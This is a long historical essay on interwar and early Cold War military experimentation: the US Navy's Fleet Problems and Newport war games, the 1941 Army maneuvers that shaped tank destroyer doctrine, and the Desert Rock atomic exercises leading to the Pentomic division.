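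Blue ships had meanwhile found Saratoga, which "sank" the cruiser Detroit with gunfire. Saratoga's own escort was short of fuel, so Detroit changed sides and escorted her. Detroit's crew broke the rules by continuing to report Saratoga's position to Blue, but Lexington was now too slow to catch her. Before dawn on 26 January, about 140 miles from the canal, Saratoga began launching 70 planes. They reached the locks at about seven o'clock and took the defenders completely by surprise. The umpires ruled the locks destroyed and the canal unusable. Black lost no planes to enemy action, though several ran low on fuel and had to land and "surrender".

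Then Blue's battleships found Saratoga in fog and scored a simulated sinking at fairly close range. A submarine scored another soon afterward. McCue adds a third, by planes from Lexington, and a fourth attempt the next day, when Blue's land-based aircraft mistakenly attacked Lexington, their own side's carrier. The umpires let Saratoga keep operating throughout. The accounts also disagree on which locks her planes hit, and McCue notes that historians of the Fleet Problems have been dismayed by how much of the record is missing.

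Observers that morning saw a carrier slip past a large defending fleet, launch 70 planes in poor light and put them over a target more than a hundred miles away. These observations bear on the second and third links of the chain, whether crews can do it and whether an opponent can stop it. But umpires decided the damage, since nobody dropped live bombs on a lock gate. In the first Fleet Problem, in 1923, umpires had ruled that one plane with miniature bombs destroyed the canal's Gatun spillway, so they had assumed from the start that planes could wreck the canal.

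Langley had broken down, and using a single seaplane to represent her whole air group distorted another part of the attack. The defenders took little notice of the seaplane until its pilot landed at the Atlantic end of the canal and explained what he was supposed to have bombed. Their failure to react is not evidence of how they would have responded to a full squadron.

The senior officers disagreed about what the raid meant. Admiral Henry Wiley, who commanded the whole US Fleet, devoted half his report to aviation and worried about how often the carriers had been in great danger. Pratt thought that disabling the canal was worth risking a carrier, and even losing her. Both had the facts right but differed on the fourth link, whether the result justified the possible loss of a carrier. An exercise couldn't settle that, because the answer depended on how the rest of the war would go. In McCue's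 terms the raid was an exploration, since nobody had decided beforehand which outcome would count against operating carriers independently.

### From scouting to striking

A few months before the raid, an officer complained in an article for the U.S. Naval Institute (1928) that people still talked about airplanes versus surface ships instead of airplanes as weapons of surface ships. In the exercises of the mid-1920s, carriers had mostly supported the battleships. One history that McCue quotes dates the fleet's acceptance of carriers to Fleet Problem IX, but the argument about where they should go was just beginning.

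Fleet Problem X, in 1930, tested carriers against each other. Saratoga changed sides and joined Langley in the Blue fleet, while Black had only Lexington. For days neither side could find the other. Then Lexington's planes spotted Saratoga. By striking first, they beat a larger force, putting both Blue carriers out of action in successive attacks. After Fleet Problem XI, later that year, officers recommended bigger scouting squadrons, planes with much longer range, and cruisers and destroyers that would stay and train with one carrier. Two years later the commanders in Fleet Problem XIII faced a very different situation and still made the enemy carrier their first target.

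The most detailed surviving account is of an exercise outside the numbered series, a raid on the Hawaiian island of Oahu that the carriers' commander described in the U.S. Navy's *Operations of the BLUE Air Force in Grand Joint Exercise No. 4* (1932). At dawn on Sunday, 7 February 1932, in squalls and a rough sea, Saratoga and Lexington launched about 150 planes from some forty miles off the coast. Army troops, aircraft and some submarines were defending the island, but the planes met little opposition over the airfields, and all of them returned.

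The report also describes many problems. Several squadrons had attacked dummy aircraft, and some pilots found out only later. The strong wind forced the carriers to slow to between six and ten knots while planes took off and landed, which made the ships easy targets. The submarine S-42 fired two torpedoes at Saratoga from 2,500 yards, and an umpire assessed 19 percent damage. Less than an hour later, S-42 fired four at Lexington from 1,800 yards, and an umpire ruled that they did no damage.

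Everyone in the Navy agreed by then that carriers were easy to hurt, but officers disagreed about how to protect them. In 1929 Taylor had kept Lexington with her own side's battleships for protection, and she had blundered from there into Black's battle line. In Fleet Problem XIV, in 1933, two battleships caught her again and the umpires ruled her sunk. Friedman says the War College games pointed toward keeping carriers apart from the other ships. Ernest King, who later commanded the whole Navy, had played in the 1933 game and also wanted to separate carriers from the main body. But a carrier on her own has fewer guns nearby to defend her against aircraft.

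The 1937 exercise took up this question and, according to McCue, reached no strong conclusion. A former dive-bomber pilot, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, traces the change from 1926, when Langley was an auxiliary, to 1940, when carrier groups struck at long range, independently of the battleships. After those fourteen years, many officers still expected battleships to decide the war. Filipoff points out that planners often scripted the exercises to make sure that the two battle lines met. Those exercises couldn't show whether carriers would have prevented a battleship duel.

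### Why the repetition helped

A squall can decide a single exercise, so if the side that found the enemy carrier first had won only in 1930, it might have been lucky. Officers had better reason to believe that finding the carrier first was an advantage after different commanders, in different seas and with different missions, kept reaching that conclusion. Each new opponent also attacked a different weak point. In 1924 an ensign named Hederman, who had graduated the year before, "blocked" the canal for Black, the side opposing its defenders. StrategyPage's *From the Archives* counts this among Black's highly creative special operations.

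Exercises with real ships revealed problems that nobody had thought to write a rule for, such as the wind that slowed the carriers off Oahu. They also gave the staff practice in tasks that look trivial on a chart, such as refueling at sea. On the way to Hawaii in 1932, the two carriers refueled seven destroyers while steaming at six knots. The work took from 6:00 a.m. to 3:30 p.m., and Saratoga's captain thought it was the only day of the passage on which they could have done it without damage.

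The Navy used the critiques to turn such experiences into changes. Russell (2021), in *The Interwar Navy's Lessons in Preparing for Great Power Conflict*, credits the Fleet Problems with showing the Navy the value of circular formations against air attack and of independent task forces. The fleet could try both ideas again within a year, without new ships or a vote in Congress.

But a Fleet Problem was so expensive that everyone had to get a chance to play, as a naval officer once told Friedman. If the two fleets had missed each other, the Navy would have spent a fortune for nothing. On a game board, they could miss each other. One game at Newport, soon after 1933, gave players a useful lesson about the size of the Pacific that no admiral would have paid to learn at sea. The American fleet slipped away to the north, and the player commanding the Japanese side spent weeks of game time looking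 for it.

### The 1933 report

The clearest case of the program changing a plan came from the games. For years the Navy had intended to steam straight across the Pacific to relieve the Philippines and destroy the Japanese fleet on arrival, a plan officers called the "through ticket to Manila". The American side usually won the big game at Newport because it had more ships.

In 1933 Captain Van Auken, who evaluated the games, examined the condition of the winning ships. He and his staff laid out the results of several years' games side by side, with each fleet's ships, route and losses. Most of the American battleships had finished the latest game with underwater damage and would have to keep their pumps running. The southern Philippines had no dry docks or repair yards, and Manila had fallen before the fleet could arrive. The Japanese ships could go home for repairs. Van Auken concluded that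 the Americans would win the battle, lose their ships at anchor and then lose the war.

His report went to the Chief of Naval Operations, and the Navy replaced the through ticket with a step-by-step advance from island to island, which is how it later fought. Friedman told the Hoover Institution audience that this may have been the only time such an account of a game reached the chief. He also said that American codebreakers had followed a Japanese exercise and learned that Japan had a very good way to counter the through ticket, but the planners had kept the plan for reasons he doesn't know.

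Friedman believes Van Auken could write so bluntly because the games were secret, and that nobody would have sent that memo in a more open navy. Coontz's complaints were published, which suggests that officers didn't always need secrecy to be blunt, but complaining about old submarines is easier than telling your superiors that their war plan will fail. Shortly afterward the college moved from the chief's office to the Navy's education system and lost much of its influence. Officials still sent it questions about ship designs later in the decade, but Friedman has found no replies.

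### What the exercises missed

American submarines eventually sank more than half the Japanese tonnage lost in the war, as Russell notes, but they entered it with poor tactics and the faulty Mark 14 torpedo. Filipoff describes a very cautious force whose crews expected to aim mostly by sonar, a doubtful method at the time, and had little doctrine for unrestricted attacks on merchant shipping.

The exercises had given mixed evidence. In Fleet Problem XIII aircraft easily found and attacked submarines, which may have encouraged the caution, but off Oahu the same winter S-42 got within easy range of two carriers. Roncolato cites a broader explanation from the historian Craig Felker, that the Navy concentrated on winning control of the sea in battle and so overlooked what submarines could do to an enemy's economy. An exercise that lasts a couple of weeks can't show the effect on a country of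 losing merchant ships for three years. Felker says the same focus left the Navy with a poor grasp of amphibious landings and of the supplies a long war would need.

The exercises also did little to test aircraft maintenance. Fisher (2019), in *Sustaining the Pacific Carrier Air War*, finds that the interwar leaders of naval aviation worked on technology and tactics but neglected the training of enlisted technicians. Off Oahu, only a handful of planes were damaged and the cruise was soon over, so nobody had to keep an air group flying for months.

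The Navy did practice night fighting, which went wrong for a different reason. Night torpedo attacks were a regular part of the Newport games, but the staff didn't know how good Japanese torpedoes were. An ordnance officer later complained bitterly that the college taught students to fight using details about the enemy that nobody knew. When the college had to advise on whether heavy cruisers should carry torpedoes, it consulted the game statistics, found that most cruisers sank with their torpedoes still aboard, and advised against them. American heavy cruisers went to war without torpedoes. In August 1942, the Allies lost four heavy cruisers off Savo Island when Japanese cruisers armed with torpedoes attacked at night.

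The college's advice followed correctly from its data, but the data came from a game whose rules rested partly on guesses. Similar guesses affected the gunnery rules. American officers knew that both fleets at Jutland, the great battleship battle of 1916, had scored far fewer hits than theory predicted. Their damage rules still excluded lucky hits, so the British battle cruiser Hood could not have blown up in a Newport game as she did in 1941. William Sims, the college's president after the First World War, also credited British guns with more power than they had, and used the games to argue that the Washington naval treaty of 1922 was a bad deal.

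Bombing scores were just as soft. In the Oahu raid, 15 of Lexington's planes attacked an ammunition depot from 7,000 feet with 45 bombs. Their report claimed 16 hits:

| Distance from the target | Bombs |
|---|---|
| Within 100 feet | 8 |
| Within 200 feet | 6 more |
| Within 300 feet | 2 more |
| Farther away, or not reported | 29 |

Counting only the bombs within 100 feet would halve the score, from 36 percent to 18. A depot, unlike a ship, also doesn't move. Even bombs that hit a ship could fail to explode. McCue describes the 1921 trials against the old German battleship Ostfriesland, which was neither moving nor shooting back. In the first round of heavy bombing, aircraft dropped 33 medium bombs. Nine hit, and only two of those exploded.

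Finally, Americans played the Japanese side and, according to Friedman, made decisions as Americans would. The students attended lectures on Japanese thinking, but he has seen no game that really incorporated it.

### Did the Fleet Problems win the Pacific war?

The popular claim that the games and exercises produced the navy that beat Japan is usually supported with a remark by Nimitz, who said that the War College had played out the war so thoroughly that only the kamikaze attacks came as a surprise. Logel points out that the quotation took its familiar form in 1962, in letters between the college and the retired admiral. The remark is also hard to reconcile with the Battle of Savo Island in August 1942, when the Allies lost four cruisers to a surprise Japanese night attack.

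The exercises can't explain the number of ships. Barrett, in *An Analysis of the Causal Factors Behind the United States Navy's Warship-Building*, counts 343 warships in commission on 7 December 1941 and another 344 under construction. Enders, in *The Vinson Navy*, credits this fleet to President Franklin Roosevelt and Carl Vinson, the Navy's chief supporter in Congress. Aircraft also improved for reasons other than the exercises. The Naval History and Heritage Command lists better engines, smaller radios and more accurate bombsights among the advances of the 1930s. With weak planes, carriers would have remained scouts regardless of what their admirals had learned.

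The exercises more likely changed how the Navy used its ships, and the evidence for this is fairly strong. Officers tried carrier task forces, escorts and first strikes at sea for a decade before they needed them, and a documented report led to a change in the war plan. Even so, Roncolato says it took two years of hard combat to find the right commanders, doctrine and equipment. There is also no way to observe how the Navy would have fought without the Fleet Problems. Japan's example casts some doubt on whether free play was essential. By Friedman's account, Japanese officers rehearsed their own plans more than they fought each other in exercises, yet they massed six carriers for a single strike in 1941.

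The Japanese aimed that strike at Oahu. American carriers had raided the island successfully in 1932 and again in Fleet Problem XIX in 1938, when Saratoga's planes flew attacks very similar to theirs. The raiders' commanders could apply what they learned about carriers in the next exercise. But the Army and the Navy shared responsibility for defending the island, so no one at the Navy's critiques could have fixed the defenses alone.

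## Umpired maneuvers: tanks and antitank guns in 1941

The Navy held its Fleet Problems repeatedly, so a later exercise might reveal an umpire's bad guess in an earlier one. The US Army had much less time. It held two huge maneuvers, in Louisiana in September 1941 and in the Carolinas in November, partly to find out whether antitank guns could stop massed tanks. The umpires' scores suggested that they could, and by the time the United States entered the war in December, the Army was building a large new force of "tank destroyers". But the headquarters that issued the scoring rules had written them in a way that favored the guns, which accounted for much of that result.

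### McNair's idea

Germany's defeat of France in 1940 alarmed American officers. Gabel (1985), in *Seek, Strike, and Destroy*, a history of the tank destroyers published by the Army's staff college, describes reports that 6,000 German tanks had swamped the Allies. Germany had actually used about 2,200, fewer than the Allies had. The French had relied on antitank guns. They had about ten per kilometer of front, which they calculated could cope with 50 tanks, but where the Germans broke through, they attacked with up to 100 tanks per kilometer.

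General Lesley McNair, chief of staff of General Headquarters, which organized and trained the Army's ground forces, thought the remedy was more and better guns, organized differently. Guns spread evenly along a front will mostly be in the wrong place when tanks attack, so McNair favored holding many of them back in mobile groups that could rush to the threatened spot. He also argued that it was wasteful to use a $35,000 tank to destroy another tank when a much cheaper gun could do it and leave American tanks free to attack.

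In August 1941 he ordered Third Army to form three of these groups for the fall maneuvers. Each had three battalions of guns, plus scout cars, engineers and a few platoons of riflemen. They trained to find enemy tanks, reach them before the tanks could deploy, and destroy them with massed fire. According to Defense Media Network's *The Last and Largest Wargame Before World War II*, McNair wanted the Louisiana maneuvers to test both tank warfare and antitank defense.

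McNair also issued the rules, U.S. Army General Headquarters' *Umpire Manual* (1941), in February. He probably didn't mean to favor the mobile groups, which he formed only six months later. But in April he wrote that he had missed no chance to press for better antitank defense, and people who push for a weapon tend to believe generous estimates of it. He also delivered the critique after the Louisiana maneuvers, so the same officer promoted the idea, issued the rules for testing it and announced the result.

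### How umpires scored a tank attack

When two units met in the 1941 maneuvers, umpires raised white flags to halt everyone and conferred. They scored infantry by adding up points for the weapons in action, such as one for a rifle and ten for a heavy machine gun. Attackers needed at least twice the defenders' total to advance, and usually three or four times as much. These rules drew on First World War experience, and the manual included a warning that umpires usually assessed far heavier losses than real combat produced.

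The Army had no comparable experience of massed tanks, so its figures for tanks were mostly guesses. An umpire rode in the leading tank of each formation. When he saw an orange flag, which meant that an antitank gun was firing, he stopped the tanks and worked out how many they had lost:

| What the tanks were doing | Armored vehicles lost |
|---|---|
| Charging a gun that opened fire at 500 yards or more | 3 per gun |
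| Charging a gun that opened fire at 300 yards or more | 2 per gun |
| Charging a gun that opened fire at 150 yards or more | 1 per gun |
| Not charging, 500 to 1,000 yards from the gun | 1 per gun per minute |
| Not charging, less than 500 yards from the gun | 1 per gun per half-minute |

The guns were in much less danger. Umpires could rule a gun lost only if tanks overran it, which happened "when an armored vehicle reaches the gun without being ruled out of action". In a real attack, other tanks and artillery would be firing at the guns as the tanks advanced. U.S. Army General Headquarters acknowledged this in the manual, but added that such losses "will be comparatively small, and it is impracticable to determine them". The umpires therefore counted them as zero, so the maneuvers could not test how many guns would survive supporting fire, which is one of the main things to learn about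 antitank guns.

An amendment changed some of this. The original manual treated every .50-caliber machine gun and every cannon as an effective antitank weapon. The amended version set limits:

| Weapon | Effective against |
|---|---|
| 37-mm and 75-mm antitank guns | Light tanks up to 1,000 yards, medium tanks up to 500 |
| .50-caliber machine guns of infantry heavy weapons companies | Light tanks up to 1,000 yards |
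| .50-caliber machine guns on vehicles | Scout cars and half-tracks up to 500 yards, but no tanks |

The amended text also allowed artillery, mortars and foot soldiers to "neutralize" an antitank gun, meaning silence it for a time. Gabel describes the rules more harshly, writing that they gave 37-mm guns and even .50-caliber machine guns an unwarranted effect, and that a tank could destroy a gun only by overrunning it. If the umpires used the amended text that fall, his summary omits both the distinction between machine guns and the ways other arms could silence an antitank gun. But he is right that tank crews still couldn't destroy an antitank gun by shooting at it.

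The umpires also overestimated the range of antitank guns. They credited the 37-mm gun with an effective range of 500 yards against medium tanks from any direction. In Tunisia in 1943, American crews found that it could damage most German tanks only from the side or rear, at less than 400 yards. The error about direction matters more than the extra hundred yards, because a tank's thickest armor faces the gun it is charging.

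### Louisiana and the Carolinas

In Louisiana, Second Army began with two armored divisions and Third Army with the three mobile groups. Antitank guns thwarted the tanks nearly every time. In his critique, McNair called this an outstanding feature of the maneuver and said the mobile gun defense promised "marked success", although he granted that the terrain had hampered the tanks.

The details support McNair much less. Of the nine battalions in the mobile groups, only one took part in a major antitank action in two weeks. Guns that belonged to the infantry divisions scored the vast majority of the "kills", mostly from fairly static positions. Observers reported little faith in the mobile groups. Even if the umpires scored every kill fairly, the results supported giving guns to divisions, which was not McNair's idea.

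The mobile units did better in the Carolinas in November. First Army, the Blue side, had the three groups and formed three more, which it called Tank Attackers. HistoryNet describes all six as a test of McNair's concept. The strongest, Tank Attacker 1, included a battalion with 75-mm guns on half-tracks, as well as infantry, artillery, engineers and some tanks.

On 20 November, a Blue antitank force caught Red's 69th Armored Regiment miles behind Blue lines near Albemarle, North Carolina. The regiment had almost no infantry. Blue gunners covered every way out, and when the Red tanks charged, the umpires ruled them destroyed. The Blue half-tracks then drove into the camp firing, and the commander of the armored division escaped in a light aircraft.

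Over six days, umpires ruled that the two Red armored divisions had lost 844 tanks, 82 more than their authorized strength. The total could exceed that strength because tanks ruled out of action returned at midnight. This made sense for training because it kept crews practicing, but it makes the total hard to interpret. In war, the first day's losses, which Time magazine put at 200, would have left fewer tanks to lose on the second.

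General Jacob Devers, who headed the Armored Force, blamed the rules for the scores: "We were licked by a set of umpire rules." The observers had other explanations. One attributed the antitank units' success to piecemeal attacks by the armor. Another credited the half-track battalion's results to misuse of the Red tanks and to the energy of the battalion's commander. They noted repeatedly that the armored units had too little infantry. Time magazine gave much the same explanation that week, adding that the tanks had been on the defensive, in an army half the size of its opponent.

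Devers had an obvious interest in blaming the rules, and the rules can't explain why commanders sent tanks forward in small groups without infantry. But the rules and the bad tactics were probably connected. A tank crew that couldn't knock out a gun from a distance had a reason to charge it, and charging tanks took the heaviest losses under the umpires' table.

### Scoring the same battle twice

The Army could have separated these explanations cheaply by scoring the same encounters under several sets of rules. Suppose 30 tanks charge ten guns, which open fire at 500 yards. Under the manual each gun stops three tanks, so the umpire rules all 30 destroyed and no gun lost. The multiplication alone gives this result, without any troops in the field. Now suppose that each gun stops only two tanks, or that artillery and stationary tanks silence half the guns before the charge:

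| Tanks stopped by each gun | Guns silenced beforehand | Tanks lost | Tanks that reach the guns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| 3 | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |

Neither change is extreme. Two tanks per gun is the manual's figure for guns that open fire at 300 yards. Yet the outcome changes from the destruction of the whole attacking force to a breakthrough by two thirds of it.

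A result that changes this much with the rules mainly reflects the rules. The next step would have been a trial to settle the disputed number, for instance by having tank crews try to find and hit hidden dummy guns before reaching them. The outcome at Albemarle might have stayed the same under every plausible set of rules, which would make it better evidence about the forces, since a surrounded regiment without infantry could easily have lost under fairer rules. That would have suggested that the regiment lost because of its predicament, and given the Army reason not to expect the same success against tanks supported by infantry and artillery.

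Scoring the battle twice would have required a written record of how many tanks and guns took part in each encounter, at what range the guns opened fire, and which other troops supported each side. Umpires already had to find out most of this to make their rulings. A later edition, the War Department's *Umpire Manual* (1944), has a separate paragraph on fire duels next to the one on antitank guns, so the Army apparently came to think such exchanges were not too difficult to score.

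Rescoring the maneuver under other rules still can't show how the players would have acted under those rules. If tank crews had been able to destroy guns from a distance, they might never have charged, and the later fights would then have been different too. To find out, the Army would have had to rerun at least part of the maneuver. The same limits apply when software decides the losses, as in the 2002 Millennium Challenge exercise, or when a language model acts as judge.

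### Two responses to the same scores

Embarrassed by the maneuvers, the Armored Force designed a new division with more infantry in proportion to tanks, so that the arms could fight together. This was a sound decision even if Devers was right about the rules, because the observers' complaints about missing infantry didn't depend on how many tanks each gun had killed.

The antitank forces got no similar review because they seemed to have won. On 3 December McNair told the Secretary of War that the Armored Force, though sometimes badly handled, had failed to get decisive results against the new antitank units. He recommended building up the antitank units.

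The build-up was already under way. On 18 August, a month before Louisiana, the War Department's planning branch for antitank warfare had estimated that an army of 55 divisions would need 220 antitank battalions, about a quarter of the Army's ground combat strength. In October a meeting in the Chief of Staff's office adopted the same ratio of four battalions per division for planning, and renamed the battalions "tank destroyers" for psychological reasons. The scores from the maneuvers therefore confirmed a plan that senior officers had largely settled on, and it's unclear what score would have led them to drop it.

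On 27 November the War Department ordered the activation of 53 tank destroyer battalions under General Headquarters. A few days later it transferred the divisions' antitank battalions to General Headquarters as well, although guns under divisional control had provided most of the antitank defense in Louisiana. The infantry divisions kept only the smaller antitank companies in their regiments.

The new branch started writing its doctrine in January 1942 and published it as a manual in June. Tank destroyers had a single purpose, to destroy enemy tanks. They would wait in reserve, race to any breakthrough and attack from the flanks, relying on speed instead of armor for protection. Gabel thinks the Albemarle fight probably became the manual's model operation. The manual also described enemy tanks that resembled the American armor of 1941, mostly light tanks that attacked in large masses at top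 speed and tried to overrun antitank guns. The Army had never tested the full doctrine in a large maneuver with its other arms.

### Tank destroyers in combat

The Germans fought differently in Tunisia. Their tanks advanced a little, stopped while the crews watched through binoculars, and advanced again, with antitank guns, infantry and artillery close by. One American general said the tanks could move so slowly that an observer had to line them up against a landmark to be sure they were moving. Tank destroyers that went looking for them tended to run into hidden guns. The doctrine's main weakness was in the third of the four links, because it assumed that enemy tanks would come without the troops who protected them.

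Division commanders also refused to leave three dozen guns idle in the rear, waiting for a mass attack. They split up the battalions and used the guns to protect infantry at the front. In March 1943 General Eisenhower's headquarters told units not to use tank destroyers to seek out enemy tanks.

A complete battalion met and stopped a concerted tank attack only once in North Africa and Italy. At El Guettar on 23 March 1943, the 601st battalion, with a company from another, faced about 50 German tanks and reportedly destroyed 30. The battalion lost about 20 of its 28 half-track guns, and the other company lost seven vehicles. At the 1941 rate of three tanks for each gun, the half-tracks alone could have stopped 84 tanks. The comparison is rough because that rate applied only to tanks charging a gun, but it suggests that the umpires' figures were far from the results of this battle, especially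 for gun losses.

Supporters could point to El Guettar as proof that the doctrine worked when commanders followed it, and they argued that it had never been fairly tested. Knell (2019), in *Doctrine and Its Use 1939-1943*, a thesis by an Army major, also supports their case by defending the broader principle of keeping specialized units in a pool above the division. He argues that the principle succeeded at Kasserine Pass in February 1943, where American troops suffered embarrassing local defeats but moved reinforcements quickly enough to halt the German advance. He thinks it also put the units at the front at greater risk.

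This is a good argument for pooling, but it gives little support to the idea of hunting tanks. The force that stopped one of the main German thrusts near Kasserine was defending, and it combined tanks, artillery and parts of two tank destroyer battalions.

In December 1944 the Germans finally launched the mass attack that the doctrine had been written for, with ten armored divisions taking part in their Ardennes offensive. By then the tank destroyers were so scattered among other units that nobody could gather them, and retreating troops had jammed the roads they would have needed. They fought in small groups and still received credit for 306 enemy tanks. First Army lost 77 tank destroyers in the first week, 65 of them towed guns. McNair had always preferred towed guns because they were cheaper and easier to hide, and his command had ordered half of all battalions to use them.

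So the weapons and crews were often very useful even though the doctrine was not. They served as extra artillery, shot up bunkers and followed infantry attacks, mostly in ways the units had worked out for themselves. A postwar board of senior artillery officers reviewed the records of 49 battalions in Europe and found that they had destroyed an average of 34 tanks and self-propelled guns each. The board praised the tank destroyer as a versatile weapon, found that the battalions hadn't followed the doctrine, and recommended abolishing the separate force. Devers, who by then commanded the Army's ground forces, let the program lapse, and the Tank Destroyer Center closed in November 1945.

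## Experimental units: mechanized, atomic and air assault forces

The US Army published its tank destroyer doctrine before any large force had practiced all of it. An army can avoid this by building a unit around a new concept and letting it train, fail and reorganize for a year or two before anyone writes the manual. This also gives crews time to learn the new equipment, and their lack of practice with it was one of the problems Kass found most often. But the unit still needs a good opponent to train against, and its officers soon have a career interest in its success.

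### Britain's mechanized force

Britain assembled its Experimental Mechanized Force on Salisbury Plain in the summer of 1927. The force combined a battalion of medium tanks with armored cars, tiny scouting tanks, motorized machine gunners, engineers and mechanized artillery. Its supporters wanted to know whether these units could fight as one formation, without waiting for infantry on foot. In exercises that September, it outmaneuvered a larger force of ordinary infantry and cavalry. But its vehicles traveled at different speeds, so columns stretched and bunched, and commanders without enough radios struggled to control them.

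The War Office disbanded the force after the 1928 season. Senior officers argued that they had learned what they could from it with the vehicles available, and some worried that favoring it was hurting morale in the infantry and cavalry. The army used the lessons in a 1929 manual on mechanized formations, but it no longer had a permanent unit in which to correct its mistakes.

Germany kept its experimental formations and changed them. *Military Experimentation* (Krepinevich, 2001) describes a 1937 maneuver in which a panzer division broke through so quickly that it decided a seven-day exercise in four days. A series of such exercises also showed that the first panzer division had far too many tanks for its other troops, so the Germans halved the number of tanks and added engineers and other supporting units.

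### Maneuvers beside real bombs

Nuclear weapons were much harder to experiment with. From 1951 to 1957 the US Army ran the Desert Rock exercises, in which troops maneuvered near real nuclear explosions in Nevada. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the test site, set many of the rules.

For the first exercise, in the fall of 1951, a battalion of paratroopers dug a defensive position 3,500 yards from the planned explosion, left most of its equipment there and withdrew seven miles. After the blast, trucks brought the soldiers back to inspect the position and attack across part of the contaminated ground. U.S. Army's *Exercise Desert Rock I* gives the share of equipment that still worked at each distance from ground zero, the point directly below the explosion:

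| Distance from ground zero | Equipment still serviceable |
|---|---|
| 1,000 yards | 61% |
| 1,500 yards | 86% |
| 2,500 yards | 93% |
| 3,500 yards | 100% |

The staff also estimated casualties, using animals placed near the blast. They expected very few casualties beyond 1,000 yards among troops who were well dug in and had been warned. Troops attacking in the open would be completely ineffective within 1,500 yards and 30 percent ineffective at 3,500. The staff then estimated the effect of one such bomb on a standard infantry division. The division would lose at most about one of its nine battalions if it was dug in and well spread out, and about two in a tighter formation. Spreading out further would reduce the losses but leave gaps that an enemy could get through.

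The general in charge said that one test couldn't justify a major change in doctrine, and the report recommended no change in doctrine and no major reorganization of the division. It recommended more tests, under conditions chosen by the Army instead of the commission. Its conclusion about morale, that trained troops had shown no unusual psychological reaction, was less cautious, because these troops had been seven miles away and had known the bomb was coming.

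### Task Force Razor

The Army got closer in 1955, though not under conditions of its own choosing. About 8,000 people took part in that year's exercise, Desert Rock VI, according to the Defense Nuclear Agency. On 5 May a reinforced tank battalion called Task Force Razor waited for the explosion of a 30-kiloton device, about twice as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, with its leading tanks 3,200 yards from ground zero. The Army wanted to know how close a tank battalion could be to such an explosion, how soon it could advance, and in what formation.

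The tanks were firing within half a minute of the blast and moving within about eight minutes. They covered roughly four miles in 57 minutes, through dust so thick that many drivers turned on their lights. The blast did not damage the tanks and only knocked some panels loose in the armored personnel carriers.

The Armored School's *Exercise Desert Rock VI. Armored Task Force. Report of Test* (1955) shows how much the rules shaped this performance. The commission banned movement after ten o'clock the night before the shot, so the battalion couldn't drive up to its attack position as it would in war. Half an hour before the explosion, the crews had to switch off their engines and radios. They turned their turrets backward, taped over their sights and talked by field telephone. The scout and mortar platoons stayed out of the forward positions because their vehicles had no armor. Weather delayed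 the shot three times, and by the time it was fired, the crews had rehearsed the movement of almost every vehicle.

The direction of the attack was also artificial. Near ground zero, the task force turned left by about 90 degrees. *The Pentomic Era* (Bacevich, 1986), a history of the Army in the 1950s, attributes the turn to a radiation reading of 10 roentgens per hour inside the leading tanks. The Armored School also mentions the radiation limit but says the commission's cameras and instruments blocked the way ahead.

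The school called the tactical play "relatively unimportant" and the test as a whole tremendously important, partly because it gave soldiers confidence in their equipment. It also said the results had "proved conclusively" that existing armor was highly suitable for use with atomic weapons. The results proved much less than that, because the tanks had survived one explosion at one distance on open desert. The school thought heavily wooded ground near ground zero would probably be impassable, and much of Western Europe, where the Army expected to fight, was forest, hills and towns.

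Bacevich quotes a report on a later exercise whose planners gave first priority to "demonstrating the Army at its best" and only secondary consideration to testing. An event planned that way is a demonstration, even if it produces some useful measurements.

### The participants' exposure

Participants also received radiation doses. *The Pentomic Transition* (Byler, 2020) reports that in the spring of 1953, eight volunteers sat in trenches 2,000 meters from an explosion of about 51 kilotons, and each was allowed up to 25 roentgens for the exercise. At another shot in the same series, marines in trenches 3,660 meters from ground zero attacked until their instruments showed more than 3 roentgens, and some of their film badges recorded up to 7.1. *The Atomic Crucible* (Billard, 2024) notes that committees at the time considered 0.1 roentgens a day safe. Two helicopters flew into radiation of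 more than 50 roentgens per hour before their pilots could turn away.

Some officers took the danger lightly. After Desert Rock VI, an Army physician mocked soldiers' "bugaboo of radiation" and claimed that its effects generally ended 1,500 meters from ground zero. Survivors later blamed the tests for their cancers. The government was still working out the radiation doses of troops from an infantry exercise at Smoky, a 1957 nuclear test, more than two decades later, in the Defense Nuclear Agency's *Analysis of Rad Exposure for Shot SMOKY Op PLUMBBOB* (1979).

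### No enemy in the desert

These exercises had no opposing force. In March 1955 the Marine Corps sent an experimental unit, Marine Corps Test Unit 1, to land by helicopter after an 8-kiloton nuclear explosion. The helicopters moved the troops faster than planned, and the Corps judged that marines could exploit nuclear weapons with great success. However, the enemy was hypothetical, and a real one might have bombed the loading zones first.

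The troops' calm was also weak evidence. They knew when the bomb would explode, and safety officers had decided where they could stand. The test could not show how a battalion would behave after a surprise strike had killed the battalion next to it and a second strike might follow.

No one could test escalation either. The Army hoped that both sides would use small nuclear weapons against troops and spare each other's cities, but nuclear tests in Nevada could not show what frightened governments would do in a war.

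### Exercise Sage Brush

Exercise Sage Brush was large enough to show some of what Desert Rock left out. From 31 October to 15 December 1955, about 110,000 soldiers and 40,000 airmen fought a simulated atomic war in Louisiana. *The Airborne Influence on Atomic Warfare*, a chapter of a history of the Army's airborne generals, reports that umpires assessed no casualties from radioactive fallout and that players then used their imaginary weapons indiscriminately. As with the antitank guns in 1941, an omission in the scoring changed how people fought. During Carte Blanche, an exercise in Germany that June, umpires had estimated two million deaths before counting radiation.

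The Army also tested a new division design in Sage Brush. General Matthew Ridgway, then the Army's chief of staff, had ordered work on a more mobile and flexible division in April 1954. The final test report did not recommend the design, concluding that it couldn't sustain fast operations by widely scattered units. The Army closed the study in April 1956.

This result was useful because the evaluators had been willing to reject the design, but it didn't stop the Army from scattering its units. In October 1956 Ridgway's successor, General Maxwell Taylor, announced a different reorganization, and the 101st Airborne Division became its prototype that fall. Williams (2022), in *The Rise and Fall of the Pentomic Army*, credits Sage Brush with making the Army reconsider its old three-regiment division. That may be so, but doubts about the old design weren't evidence that Taylor's would work.

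### The Pentomic division

Taylor's division had five battle groups of five rifle companies each, so the Army called it "Pentomic", from "penta" and "atomic". A battle group was an enlarged battalion with its own mortars, scouts, signalers and medics, meant to fight alone if necessary. General James Gavin, one of the main thinkers behind the idea, wanted to break the division into units "you are not afraid of losing to one blast".

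In an attack, a nuclear weapon would blow a hole in the enemy's line and the troops would rush through it. In defense, battle groups would hold "islands of resistance" several miles apart. An enemy who gathered to attack one would make a good target for another nuclear weapon, although that weapon might also harm the Americans on the island.

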